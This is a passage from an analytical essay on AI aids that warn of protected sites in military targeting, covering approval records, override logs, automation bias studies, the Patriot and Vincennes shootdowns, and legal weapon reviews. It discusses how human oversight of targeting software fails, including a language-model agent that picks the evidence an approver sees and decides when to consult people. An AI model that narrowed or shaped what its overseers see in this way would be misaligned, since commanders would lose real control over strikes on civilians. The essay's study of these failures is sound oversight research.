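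How much this matters depends on how common each kind of operator is. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* says forces need three things to comply with the law: awareness of what is protected, the intent to obey, and the capability to follow through. A warning adds only awareness, which is what Adams and Clarke lack. The paper cites an analysis of over 2,000 civilian casualty incidents, which attributed the vast majority to human error. People either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. Other incidents came from deliberate decisions that the military value outweighed the harm to civilians, so they are closer to Brook's strike than to Dunn's.

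That analysis appears to cover mainly forces that reviewed every strike for legality, such as the coalition against the Islamic State. The proportions may not hold elsewhere, and the same paper cites New York Times evidence that Russia and Syria attacked medical facilities intentionally. Warnings could prevent many deaths when a force reviews its strikes for legality, but very few when it attacks such facilities on purpose.

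### Carrying out what people intend

*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the UN expert group, states that the key issue is ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On this view, if commanders intend to obey the law of war and minimise harm to civilians, weapons that carry out those intentions will help them do so.

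The working paper gives two reasons for preferring this standard to "human control". An operator may control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement if they reflexively press a button to approve whatever the system recommends. Software can also serve a person's intentions even when it takes control away from them. The paper's example is an American system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to crash into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

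It also extends the idea of an unintended engagement to cases like Clarke's. Even an attack on an authorised target could be unintended if the facts change significantly between authorisation and engagement, "for example, if a cease-fire agreement is negotiated". The commander wanted the target destroyed as part of a war that has since paused. On this view, a weapon that continues to the target is following an old instruction against the commander's present intention. The paper links the example to the rule that a weapon must end an engagement or seek new input if it can't finish within the intended time.

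The American standard works in Adams's case only if intention is read broadly. If Adams's intention is just to destroy the building in the crosshairs, a weapon that carries it out will kill the patients. But Adams means to destroy a barracks, and a weapon could act consistently with that broader intention by stopping. The aircraft system can prevent a crash without asking anyone, because almost no pilot means to hit the ground. Designers can't assume the same about hospitals, because the assumption would be right for Adams and wrong for Brook. Someone therefore has to tell the software which intention applies.

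The standard doesn't help in Dunn's case, because a weapon that perfectly carries out its operator's intent destroys the hospital as ordered. Under the Department of Defense's definition, this isn't even an unintended engagement, because the operator meant to do it. A force could therefore reduce its unintended engagements to zero while committing war crimes. The working paper is about weapon design, though, and armies have courts and discipline for people like Dunn. The department also requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war, but a weapon that carries out orders exactly does nothing to enforce that duty.

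The law itself arguably concerns what people aim at. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) argues that critics misread the rule of distinction when they object that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell targets from protected people. The rule forbids combatants to make civilians the object of attack or to attack indiscriminately. This supports the American emphasis on intention and helps explain why Adams and Dunn differ so much in law. But Adams also has a duty to verify targets, and a sincere belief does not show that anyone checked it.

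### Writing the decision down beforehand

The minimally-just weapon aborts only for protected objects that the targeting staff did not expect, so it would let Brook's strike proceed and stop Adams's. But a picture of a hospital doesn't show whether the staff expected it to be there, so the weapon must receive their expectations as data. Without that data, its designers must choose a default. Treating every protected object as unexpected would block Brook's strike, while treating every one as expected would let Adams's proceed.

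The staff must make the record before the aid raises an alarm. If an operator can declare the hospital "expected" after the warning appears, Adams, who is in a hurry and sure of the target, may do so to clear the warning, and Dunn certainly will.

A list that only names the expected objects could also do harm. Careful planners at Kunduz would have listed the hospital as expected near the intended target, but not to be hit. An aid that checked only whether the hospital was on the list would have raised no alarm when the gunship aimed at it. The record must therefore give each object's role in the plan as well as its name.

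Galliott and Scholz do not lay out such a record. A workable one would need at least the following entries, filled in here for Brook's Thursday strike.

| Entry | Brook's strike | What a mismatch would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The object as the approver understood it, with the date of the evidence | Working hospital; mortar crew firing from the courtyard since Monday; latest images Wednesday, 11:00 | In Adams's case the record says "barracks" and the aid finds a hospital |
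| The reason for attacking it, if it is normally protected | Protection lost; warning delivered Tuesday, 09:00, with a limit of 24 hours; firing continued | Dunn has no reason to give, or gives one that others can check |
| Protected objects already considered, with their place and the harm expected | About 15 patients in the north wing, some likely to be hurt; pharmacy 60 metres east, no damage expected | Sixty patients instead of 15, or a row of ambulances that nobody considered |
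| When the approval lapses | Thursday, 18:00, or earlier if the mortar crew leaves or a ceasefire begins | Clarke's approval has lapsed |
| Who approved the attack and who may renew it | The combatant commander or a named representative | Dunn has approved Dunn's own strike |

NATO's restricted target list and the American notes on places that have lost their protection already contain some of this information. Their entries describe the object, whereas the approval record would describe one decision to attack it.

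A monograph from the US Army War College, *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), also supports settling such things early. Deveraux argues that policy concentrates too much on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. People exercise most of their judgement earlier, when they choose the mission, the place and the limits. Deveraux proposes a checklist that would force units to set restrictions for each mission before they use such a weapon. The approval record would apply a similar idea to ordinary guided weapons, which Adams and Brook are most likely to be working with.

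During the attack, the aid would start from where the weapon is actually pointed and compare what it finds there with the record. It would then check the surroundings, the time and the other conditions. If an entry fails, the aid can display it. Adams learns much more from "The approval describes a barracks, but the no-strike list has a hospital here" than from "possible protected object". If everything matches, the aid needn't interrupt, so Brook sees fewer unnecessary warnings.

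Software can easily check a deadline and might be able to count people in a courtyard, but it can't detect a ceasefire negotiated elsewhere. Headquarters has to send that news to every crew and weapon, and the message may not arrive. Short expiry times on approvals limit the damage. If approvals last six hours, one can stay valid for at most six hours after a missed ceasefire message. Short expiry times also add paperwork. A target that waits three days for good weather needs 12 approvals instead of one, and an officer who signs the same form 12 times may stop reading it.

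Troops under fire can't fill in a five-entry form, but they could state in one recorded sentence what they believe the target is, which protected places are nearby and how long the request remains valid. The description has to be specific enough to rule out other possible targets, and the controller's description at Kunduz was not.

The record would not prevent a strike on the clinic in the old barracks if the aid also misidentified the building as a barracks. The aid's identification would match the approver's false belief, so the strike would pass every check.

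### When nobody holds the whole intention

Treating each operator as one person with one intention is a simplification. In a real strike, the list keeper decides what to record as protected, usually without knowing about any attack. An analyst establishes what a building is. The approver intends to destroy what the analyst described, and the crew intends to hit the building in its orders.

Adams may therefore have inherited the mistake from an analyst who wrote "barracks" a year ago. If the aid prompts Adams to confirm an intent to attack a hospital, Adams will truthfully answer no, and nobody will have checked the entry with the analyst. A better system would send the mismatch to whoever is responsible for that entry and hold the attack in the meantime if the situation allows.

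A bad intention can be just as hard to locate. If an analyst knowingly labels a hospital as a barracks, an honest approver and crew will carry out the crime. Investigating the crew's intentions would reveal nothing wrong, but comparing the target folder with the no-strike list might. The Pentagon's duty of care names the people who authorise, direct or operate weapons, but not those who keep the lists and write the folders, although other rules bind them.

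Software that interprets orders makes intention even harder to trace. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines how agents built on large language models could combine sensor data and help manage battles. A commander gives such an agent a goal in ordinary language. The agent divides it into smaller goals, assigns sensors, ranks the results and changes its priorities as new information arrives. It also determines when to consult a person, whereas in older systems engineers fixed those points in advance.

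Suppose the order is to stop the mortar fire from the eastern district by noon and to avoid medical sites. The agent might turn this into a search for vehicles that carry mortar crews, then for places where those vehicles gather, and so rank a hospital car park near the top. It would also have to interpret "medical sites", which could mean only listed hospitals or also an unmarked clinic. The commander chose neither the search criteria nor the meaning of "medical sites", and the approver may see only a ranked target and the supporting evidence.

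It is unclear how far such agents have reached the battlefield. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, battle-management software made by Anduril, and there is no public evidence that it relies on a language-model agent. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents to support everything from planning campaigns to executing strikes. A $100 million prize competition announced soon afterwards is for software that takes commands in plain language.

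Davidovic asks whether a final human decision is enough, and compares the approver to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone like the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the officer's omission explains why they are wrongful. Davidovic concludes that when an agent chooses the evidence, a human sign-off is "little more than window-dressing". Human judgement during development and testing is too remote to explain a particular strike, and real-time oversight would need another AI tool that also interprets its inputs.

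The analogy is good, but it shows less about AI than Davidovic suggests, because the officer in the story is human. Analysts have always chosen what approvers see, and subordinates have always interpreted orders. Investigators can question an analyst about a choice, though the analyst may have forgotten. An agent can log every step, but its memory changes as it works, so it may respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer. Davidovic points out that it may then be hard to tell whether the agent made a mistake or had better information.

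One of Davidovic's remedies, keeping some instructions outside the language model's power to interpret, would suit the approval record well. Engineers could make the expiry time and the coordinates of protected places read-only for the agent. Conditions such as "if the fighters leave" still need interpreting, and the approver is the right person to do it.

### Criminal intent and the logged override

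Under the law of war crimes, guilt depends heavily on the attacker's state of mind. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, distinguishes three mental states that can make someone responsible for a crime committed with an autonomous weapon. The person may intend the crime, know that it is virtually certain to result, or go ahead knowing that it could result, which is recklessness. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge from those who take part directly, while customary law sometimes accepts recklessness. The United States has not joined the court.

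An honest mistake rules out all three. A soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. Nor does someone who does not realise that a building is a hospital. Adams is therefore not a war criminal, although Adams's state may have breached its duty to take precautions and Adams may face military discipline. The American commander reasoned similarly about Kunduz. Clarke is in the same position as Adams until someone says that the fighters have left. If Clarke understands this, knows that the hospital is protected again and fires anyway, Clarke can no longer plead mistake.

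A log may be the best evidence that someone read a warning, but how much an override proves depends on how reliable the aid is. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets, only 27 percent of flags were right, so an operator who overrides one, knowing nothing else, accepts roughly a one-in-four chance of hitting something protected. That is far from virtual certainty, so the override alone would not prove knowledge, though it might support a charge of recklessness where the law allows one. If 99 percent of flags were right, the same override would be much stronger evidence that the operator knew the target was protected.

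The log must also show what the operator saw. At Kunduz, a record of outgoing email would have included the hospital's location, which never reached the crew in time. A useful log separates the moment when a warning was sent from the moments when it appeared on the screen and when someone acknowledged it. It should keep the evidence on display too. An operator who dismissed the words "possible protected object" knew much less than one who dismissed yesterday's picture of ambulances at the door. (The reported bypassing of warnings before the Minab school strike in 2026, discussed below, raises the same question.)

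Repeated overrides matter most for commanders. If a unit overrides 40 flags and 27 percent of its flags are right, about 11 of those targets were protected. The real figure could be lower, since operators may have had good reasons to reject some flags, but an officer who reads that log has cause to investigate. A commander can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about, but only if a subordinate committed one. Forty honest mistakes, however disastrous, would not create this form of liability.

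Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that so many people design, approve and use a weapon that each can blame the others (the "many hands" problem). Heller replies that when more people are involved, more of them can also have known of the danger. In one example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The officer who activated it did not know that it could not tell them apart, but the programmer did, and Heller says the programmer could be convicted of aiding and abetting. That is doubtful, because aiding normally requires that someone else committed a crime. The Rome Statute's rule on committing a crime through another person seems to fit better, because that other person may be innocent. It seems particularly apt for an analyst who deliberately mislabels a hospital.

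### Whether logging deters wrongdoing or only shifts blame

The case for deterrence is that Dunn can no longer claim ignorance. Heller finds it hard to imagine someone intentionally committing a war crime with an autonomous weapon without leaving a trace of the order or the programming. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* likewise proposes a network that would automatically record available information for legal review. Logs can also protect honest people. If Adams wrote down "barracks" before the strike and attached the folder, investigators have reason to believe the mistake was real.

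However, a log tends to record most clearly who clicked last. Even if an agent selected the evidence and an analyst wrote the label, the log may make it look as though Adams alone rejected a warning. Davidovic cites Madeleine Clare Elish's work on the "moral crumple zone", a term for how the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for failures they had little control over. Designers and commanders may even welcome an override button because it shifts responsibility for a poor warning system onto its users.

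Logging can also give operators a reason not to open warnings. Because an honest mistake is excused even when it results from gross negligence, an operator who never opens a warning may be legally safer than one who reads it and makes a difficult decision. A force can counter this by logging when the aid was off, who switched it off and which warnings nobody opened. It can also discipline people for failing to check, which does not require proof of criminal intent.

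Neither side has much evidence on whether override logs deter unlawful attacks, and no public study appears to compare similar forces with and without them. Deterrence seems most plausible where people outside the operator's unit read the logs and the force already punishes unlawful attacks. It seems least plausible where leaders order attacks on hospitals, because those leaders control the log. A shared record of notifications, held outside the attacking force, would be harder for those leaders to alter, though it could not show who read the coordinates.

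A log used only for prosecution would also lose most of its value, because so many accidental attacks come from error. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to require investigations of unintended engagements and to consider a reporting database like the one it uses for aviation accidents, so that trainers and developers can learn from these incidents. Learning and prosecution conflict, because operators who expect a prosecutor to read their reasons will write defensively. Military aviation handles this conflict by separating safety investigations from disciplinary ones, and a force could do the same here, with the original log available to both.

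Either kind of investigator would need to know how long the operator had. If Adams dismissed a warning four seconds after it appeared, with the weapon about to reach its release point, the log is evidence that the warning was on the screen, but not that Adams had time to understand it, look at the building again and act differently.

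## How people use the aid's output, and the time they need

An operator with four seconds to decide can only accept or reject what the screen shows. An operator with more time could check it, but people often trust automated advice too much or too little.

Automation bias means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt, such as by firing at an ambulance that the aid has labelled an armoured vehicle. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the aid gave no prompt. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting an output the person should have believed, as when a crew dismisses a correct hospital warning because the last five were false.

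Omission is the bigger danger when an aid looks for protected objects. The aid raises a flag only when it finds something, so reviewers can easily come to read "no flag" as "cleared". No flag may mean that the software searched a recent image and found nothing, or that cloud covered the last image, the no-strike list failed to load, or nobody trained the model on that kind of building. The aid would raise no flag for the clinic in the old barracks, for example.

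In the example of 1,000 proposed targets, a reviewer who treats every unflagged target as cleared is right 931 times out of 933, so experience will seldom correct the habit. A better aid may strengthen the habit. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

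Automation bias and algorithm aversion can also both lead to an attack on the same hospital. A reviewer who trusts the aid when it flags nothing, but doubts it when it flags the hospital, will approve the attack in either case.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

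Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds per picture and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

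To measure the two biases, they used the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer for themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all counted rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
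| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all counted rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched after advice from a well-tested adviser, human or AI | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after advice from an adviser still in testing, human or AI | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. The 95 percent ranges around the model estimates, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap. Part of the gap may reflect skill at the task. In the practice rounds, the public did barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing loses little by following an adviser. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

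The figures on aversion are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice, and they say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets with five easier rounds each make 1,180 rounds, and an AI advised in about 44 percent of them, or roughly 520. They counted 516, so the total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start. A cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the true rate of aversion is well below 44 percent of those rounds, and these numbers don't show whether the cadets were better or worse than the public.

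The cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser had been tested. They switched almost twice as often when it was labelled well tested, while the label made little difference to the public. In this experiment the label did not predict whether the advice was right, although paying attention to testing seems like good judgement. A force that overstates how well it has tested an aid could mislead the users who have learned to ask about testing.

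West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training helps, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more familiar. The survey took a median of 12 minutes and no lives depended on the answers, so it doesn't show how the cadets would perform ten hours into a shift with a commander waiting. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment also could not measure errors of omission, such as treating a target as cleared because the aid did not flag it.

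### Earlier experiments with identification aids

Older laboratory work comes closer to that habit. Some combat identification aids for soldiers send a signal to a possible target, and a friendly soldier's transponder replies. If no reply comes, the aid reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has a flat battery. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave such an aid to 24 people in a simulation and told half of them how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately when the reliability changed.

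*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), by Dzindolet and colleagues, examined in one experiment both over-reliance and under-reliance on an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* examined the same question on a firing range, where 12 military police soldiers wore goggles that dimmed their sight and used an aid that was right either always or 60 percent of the time. As expected, both the dimming and the aid's reliability affected the results, but 12 people are too few for precise estimates.

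The aids in these studies distinguish friends from everyone else, and their users had seconds to decide. People reviewing a target folder have more time, and they must decide whether there are patients inside the target. The effects are probably in the same direction for them, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages. Newer research includes aids that estimate their own reliability. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues measured how 35 people assessed simulated threats at sea without such an aid, as a baseline for adding one later.

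### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and, in automatic mode, fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first case. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's display showed it coming straight at them. The software's criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's transponder should have identified it as friendly, but it had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The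 Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired on the jet.

Patriot instructors had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew made an error of commission, but they had done what the army told them to. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, placing the fault with the organisation when people trust an algorithm too much because they followed its procedures.

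The conditions in Iraq made such trust unwise. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have added about four false missile labels to the nine correct ones, making nearly a third of the labels wrong. Yet Patriot engaged all nine real missiles, and the board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Crews that doubted every label might have let a missile through. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support them.

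Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a more complicated account of the second case, which is often told as another example of blind trust. Hawley, an army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned about its automatic mode in 1992. After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a ready launcher could fire, and one did. There was no missile for the interceptor to hit, and its seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18.

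The army had added a human check, but the officer responsible either didn't know what lifting it would do or forgot under pressure. Anyone who builds a block on firing at protected objects could repeat the mistake. If lifting the block both clears the warning and releases the weapon, the screen has to show that before the operator presses anything.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use this as their example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

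The official record contradicts that account. In an endorsement published with the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that doing so was "still a matter for human judgment". Aegis had collected accurate data on the plane's position and height, but the crew misread them.

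The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. A crew member checked the plane's transponder, picked up a military code and announced an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from another aircraft, because the equipment did not follow the target automatically and was still set to listen near the airfield. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the identification. When the plane was about 15 nautical miles away, another crew member began reporting that it was descending, although it was actually climbing. The captain had less than five minutes in all, and he decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of those reports.

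Accounts differ on how much the misreadings mattered. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that they prompted the captain to treat the plane as a threat. Crowe thought the report of a descent was probably not decisive, and that without the F-14 label the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile". Crowe was defending an officer's decision, so his judgement calls for some caution. But a starting label of "assumed hostile" left the airliner little chance unless someone could prove what it was within five minutes.

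The case is therefore better evidence about displays and assumptions than about distrust of a machine. Patriot's crew believed a wrong classification, while the crew of the Vincennes misclassified the aircraft despite having correct data. In both cases, the lack of a reply also counted against the aircraft. The Tornado's transponder did not answer, and the airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Similarly, when a clinic has no flag, targeting staff take that as permission to go on.

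Crowe recommended examining a display that showed "ascending" or "descending" beside a contact. With that display, the crew would not have had to work out the direction from changing numbers. The Pentagon planned to modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### Twelve minutes per target

Staff who review planned targets have more time than either crew had, but software can take up that extra time by producing more targets. Kahn and colleagues report that with Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in 2003. That comparison covers how fast and how well the cell produced targets, but not how long anyone spent checking whether a building had become a clinic.

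Suppose 20 reviewers each work ten hours on the 1,000 proposed targets. If they take no breaks and only one person looks at each folder, they have 12 minutes per target. That is enough time to compare the coordinates with the no-strike list and look at two or three images, but not to ask an aid organisation about the building and wait for a reply.

The next table assumes that a reviewer who uses the full 12 minutes misses 10 percent of protected objects, that the aid also misses 10 percent, and that their misses are independent. The reviewers' miss rate is invented. The table also assumes that reviewers who are allowed to dismiss the aid's flags wrongly dismiss 10 percent of the correct ones.

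| Arrangement | Protected objects that get through, of 20 | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check every target without an aid | 2 | 200 hours |
| Reviewers and aid both check every target, and either can stop the strike | 0.2 | 200 hours |
| Reviewers and aid both check every target, but a reviewer may dismiss a flag | 2 | 200 hours |
| The same, but two reviewers must independently agree to dismiss a flag | 0.4 | up to 213 hours |
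| Reviewers check only the flags, and may dismiss them | 3.8 | 13 hours |

The best result is 0.2 missed objects, which comes from multiplying the 20 objects by the two miss rates (20 × 0.1 × 0.1). But every false alarm then also stops an attack, and the aid raises 49 of them. Letting reviewers dismiss flags allows most of those attacks to go ahead but eliminates the whole gain, because reviewers wrongly dismiss 1.8 of the 18 correct flags and another 0.2 objects get past both checks. Requiring two people to agree on each dismissal restores most of the gain and adds at most 13 hours of work.

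Checking only the targets the aid flags is worse than having no aid. Nobody looks at the 2 protected objects the aid misses, and reviewers dismiss 1.8 of the protected objects it flags. But this takes only 67 reviews, which two people could finish in a day, so a headquarters might adopt it and count the other 18 reviewers as savings. It could instead keep all 20 and process about 15,000 targets a day. With the same proportion of protected objects, about 57 of them would then get through each day.

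Automation bias can produce the same result without any change in the rules. If reviewers open all 1,000 folders but only glance at those without a flag, the headquarters' records would still show that a person had reviewed every target, but the reviewers may miss half or all of the protected objects that the aid missed. If they miss all of them and dismissals are allowed, 3.8 objects get through, the same number as if the headquarters had told them to check only flags.

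All these figures assume independent misses, though a reviewer and an aid looking at the same image of the old barracks will probably make the same mistake. The figures also depend on the 12 minutes. At 5,000 targets a day the same staff would have less than two and a half minutes each, and no published curve shows how quickly people's miss rate rises as their time falls. (The pace of the 2026 strikes on Iran, discussed below, makes this a practical question.)

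### How much checking the law requires

At 12 minutes a folder, reviewers find one protected object for every 50 minutes they spend on flagged targets, but only one for about every 104 hours they spend on unflagged targets. This difference helps explain the pressure to review only flagged targets.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, offers a way to judge whether those 104 hours are worth spending. Wolf argues that under Article 57, a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages. These include review time, since reviewers who spend longer on each target get through fewer of them. If a converted clinic holds ten people, the search takes about ten hours of staff work per person spared. That is hard to call excessive for an attack planned days ahead, but it can be excessive when troops are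 under fire.

Wolf also argues that the duty to verify covers every stage of using an aid, including the choice of features the software uses to distinguish targets from civilians. Otherwise, a mistake at one stage could undo careful work at another. For example, good reviewers would not make up for an aid whose designers chose features that civilians share with fighters.

Reviewers also waste time if they ask the wrong question. Wolf gives the example of a 2024 +972 Magazine report about Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to the report, the operator checked only whether the person was male. That check catches only mistakes about women, however long it takes. Israel disputes the report, and Wolf does not vouch for it.

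### Designing for better judgement

The calculation is a reason to ask reviewers to judge a target before they see the aid's output. A reviewer who has written down "barracks, soldiers visible on Tuesday" has at least looked for soldiers, and the aid's output can't have influenced that answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that demand too much effort, can increase misplaced trust. The West Point experiment can't show whether judging first helps, because everyone in it answered before seeing the advice, so there was no comparison group. Judging first saves no review time, so it suits planned strikes much better than urgent ones.

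The experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands supports telling users how reliable the aid is, but designers must choose the right numbers. Knowing that the aid finds 90 percent of protected objects may sound reassuring, but it doesn't help a reviewer interpret a flag. Designers should instead tell reviewers, for example, that about one flag in four is right and about one unflagged target in 470 is protected. A headquarters would have to keep measuring these numbers for its own target lists. If it gets them wrong, displaying them will do harm, as the US Air Force's "confidently wrong" targeting model would have done.

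The display should also give the age of the data, though a date alone may not be enough, because people may be unable to correct for old information even when they know it is old. In one simulation of infantry combat, a ten-second delay in updating the positions of friendly troops made a tracking aid far less effective, whether or not the participants knew about the delay. A target folder would probably work better if it replaced "no protected object found" with a list of what the software searched, the date of each source and what it could not search. If the last image is five months old, the screen could show "not checked" instead of an empty box.

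Fewer false alarms would also help, since some laboratory evidence suggests that false alarms damage people's use of an aid more than misses do. A more sensitive aid can therefore protect fewer people. In the earlier table of thresholds, the lower setting caught 19 protected objects instead of 18 but doubled the false alarms. If the extra false alarms lead reviewers to dismiss 15 percent of correct flags instead of 10 percent, they would stop about 16 strikes on protected objects at either setting.

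To protect review time from people who want it shortened, a headquarters could limit each reviewer to 50 targets in a ten-hour shift, which allows 12 minutes per target, and require a senior officer to sign for any increase. A timer that locks the "approve" button is a poor substitute, because a reviewer can wait 12 minutes without looking at anything. In the Tornado case, even a short delay might have helped, because the software would probably have corrected itself. But the Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, and if they had been right, a fixed pause could have killed them.

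None of this keeps a person alert through hundreds of uneventful folders. Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people who monitor automation to stay vigilant for long periods. An American general who asked for help after the Patriot shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley recommends training on "tough cases" instead of rote drills. The army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Similar errors still occurred in later Patriot tests, especially when events departed from the script.

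A headquarters could include difficult cases in daily work by adding targets it knows to be protected to the review queue. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans. The idea does not seem to have been tested on targeting staff in any published trial, so the case for it relies on the airport analogy and on calculation. Adding 20 unflagged test cases a day to the 1,000 targets would take four of the 200 hours available. Reviewers would then see a protected object in about one unflagged folder in 43, compared with one in 470 without the test cases. The test cases would have to resemble real ones, such as a converted barracks with slightly outdated images, or reviewers would learn to spot them. Staff would also have to remove every test case before anyone could approve it for attack. After ten working days the headquarters would have 200 results, enough to estimate a miss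 rate of around 10 percent to within about four percentage points.

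## Testing whether accidental attacks become rarer

A headquarters can use 200 planted test cases to estimate how often its reviewers miss a protected object, but not to determine whether its forces now attack fewer hospitals. Staff may ignore an aid that does well in trials, and staff who make better decisions may still do more harm if they order many more strikes. A force therefore needs separate measures of how well the aid recognizes protected objects, how well staff decide, and how much harm its strikes do.

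| What the force wants to know | What to measure | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Does the aid recognise protected objects? | Misses as a share of protected objects; false alarms as a share of everything else | Trials on objects whose status the testers already know |
| Do people decide better with the aid? | Attacks on protected objects that staff approve, and lawful attacks they wrongly stop, with and without the aid | Controlled exercises |
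| Does harm fall in operations? | Mistaken strikes per 100 strikes, total mistaken strikes, and civilians killed or injured | Records and investigations of real strikes |

### Weapon reviews under Article 36

The legal reviews that Article 36 requires are the main opportunity to ask for evidence about recognition. The duty to review begins while a state is still studying or developing a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that reviewers can set conditions on a weapon's use instead of rejecting it. For most targeting software, these conditions are the useful part of the review. For example, a reviewer might approve an aid for use against armoured columns in open desert but forbid its use in towns.

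Many states seem to skip the review. More than 170 are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 article that could identify fewer than 20 countries conducting such reviews. The United States and Israel, which have not joined the treaty, conduct them as a matter of policy. During the treaty negotiations, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but too few others supported it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*.

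It is also unclear whether software that only proposes targets needs a review, because the treaty does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare". Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, find a broader basis for reviews in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. That duty binds the United States too and isn't limited to new weapons or to the period before their first use.

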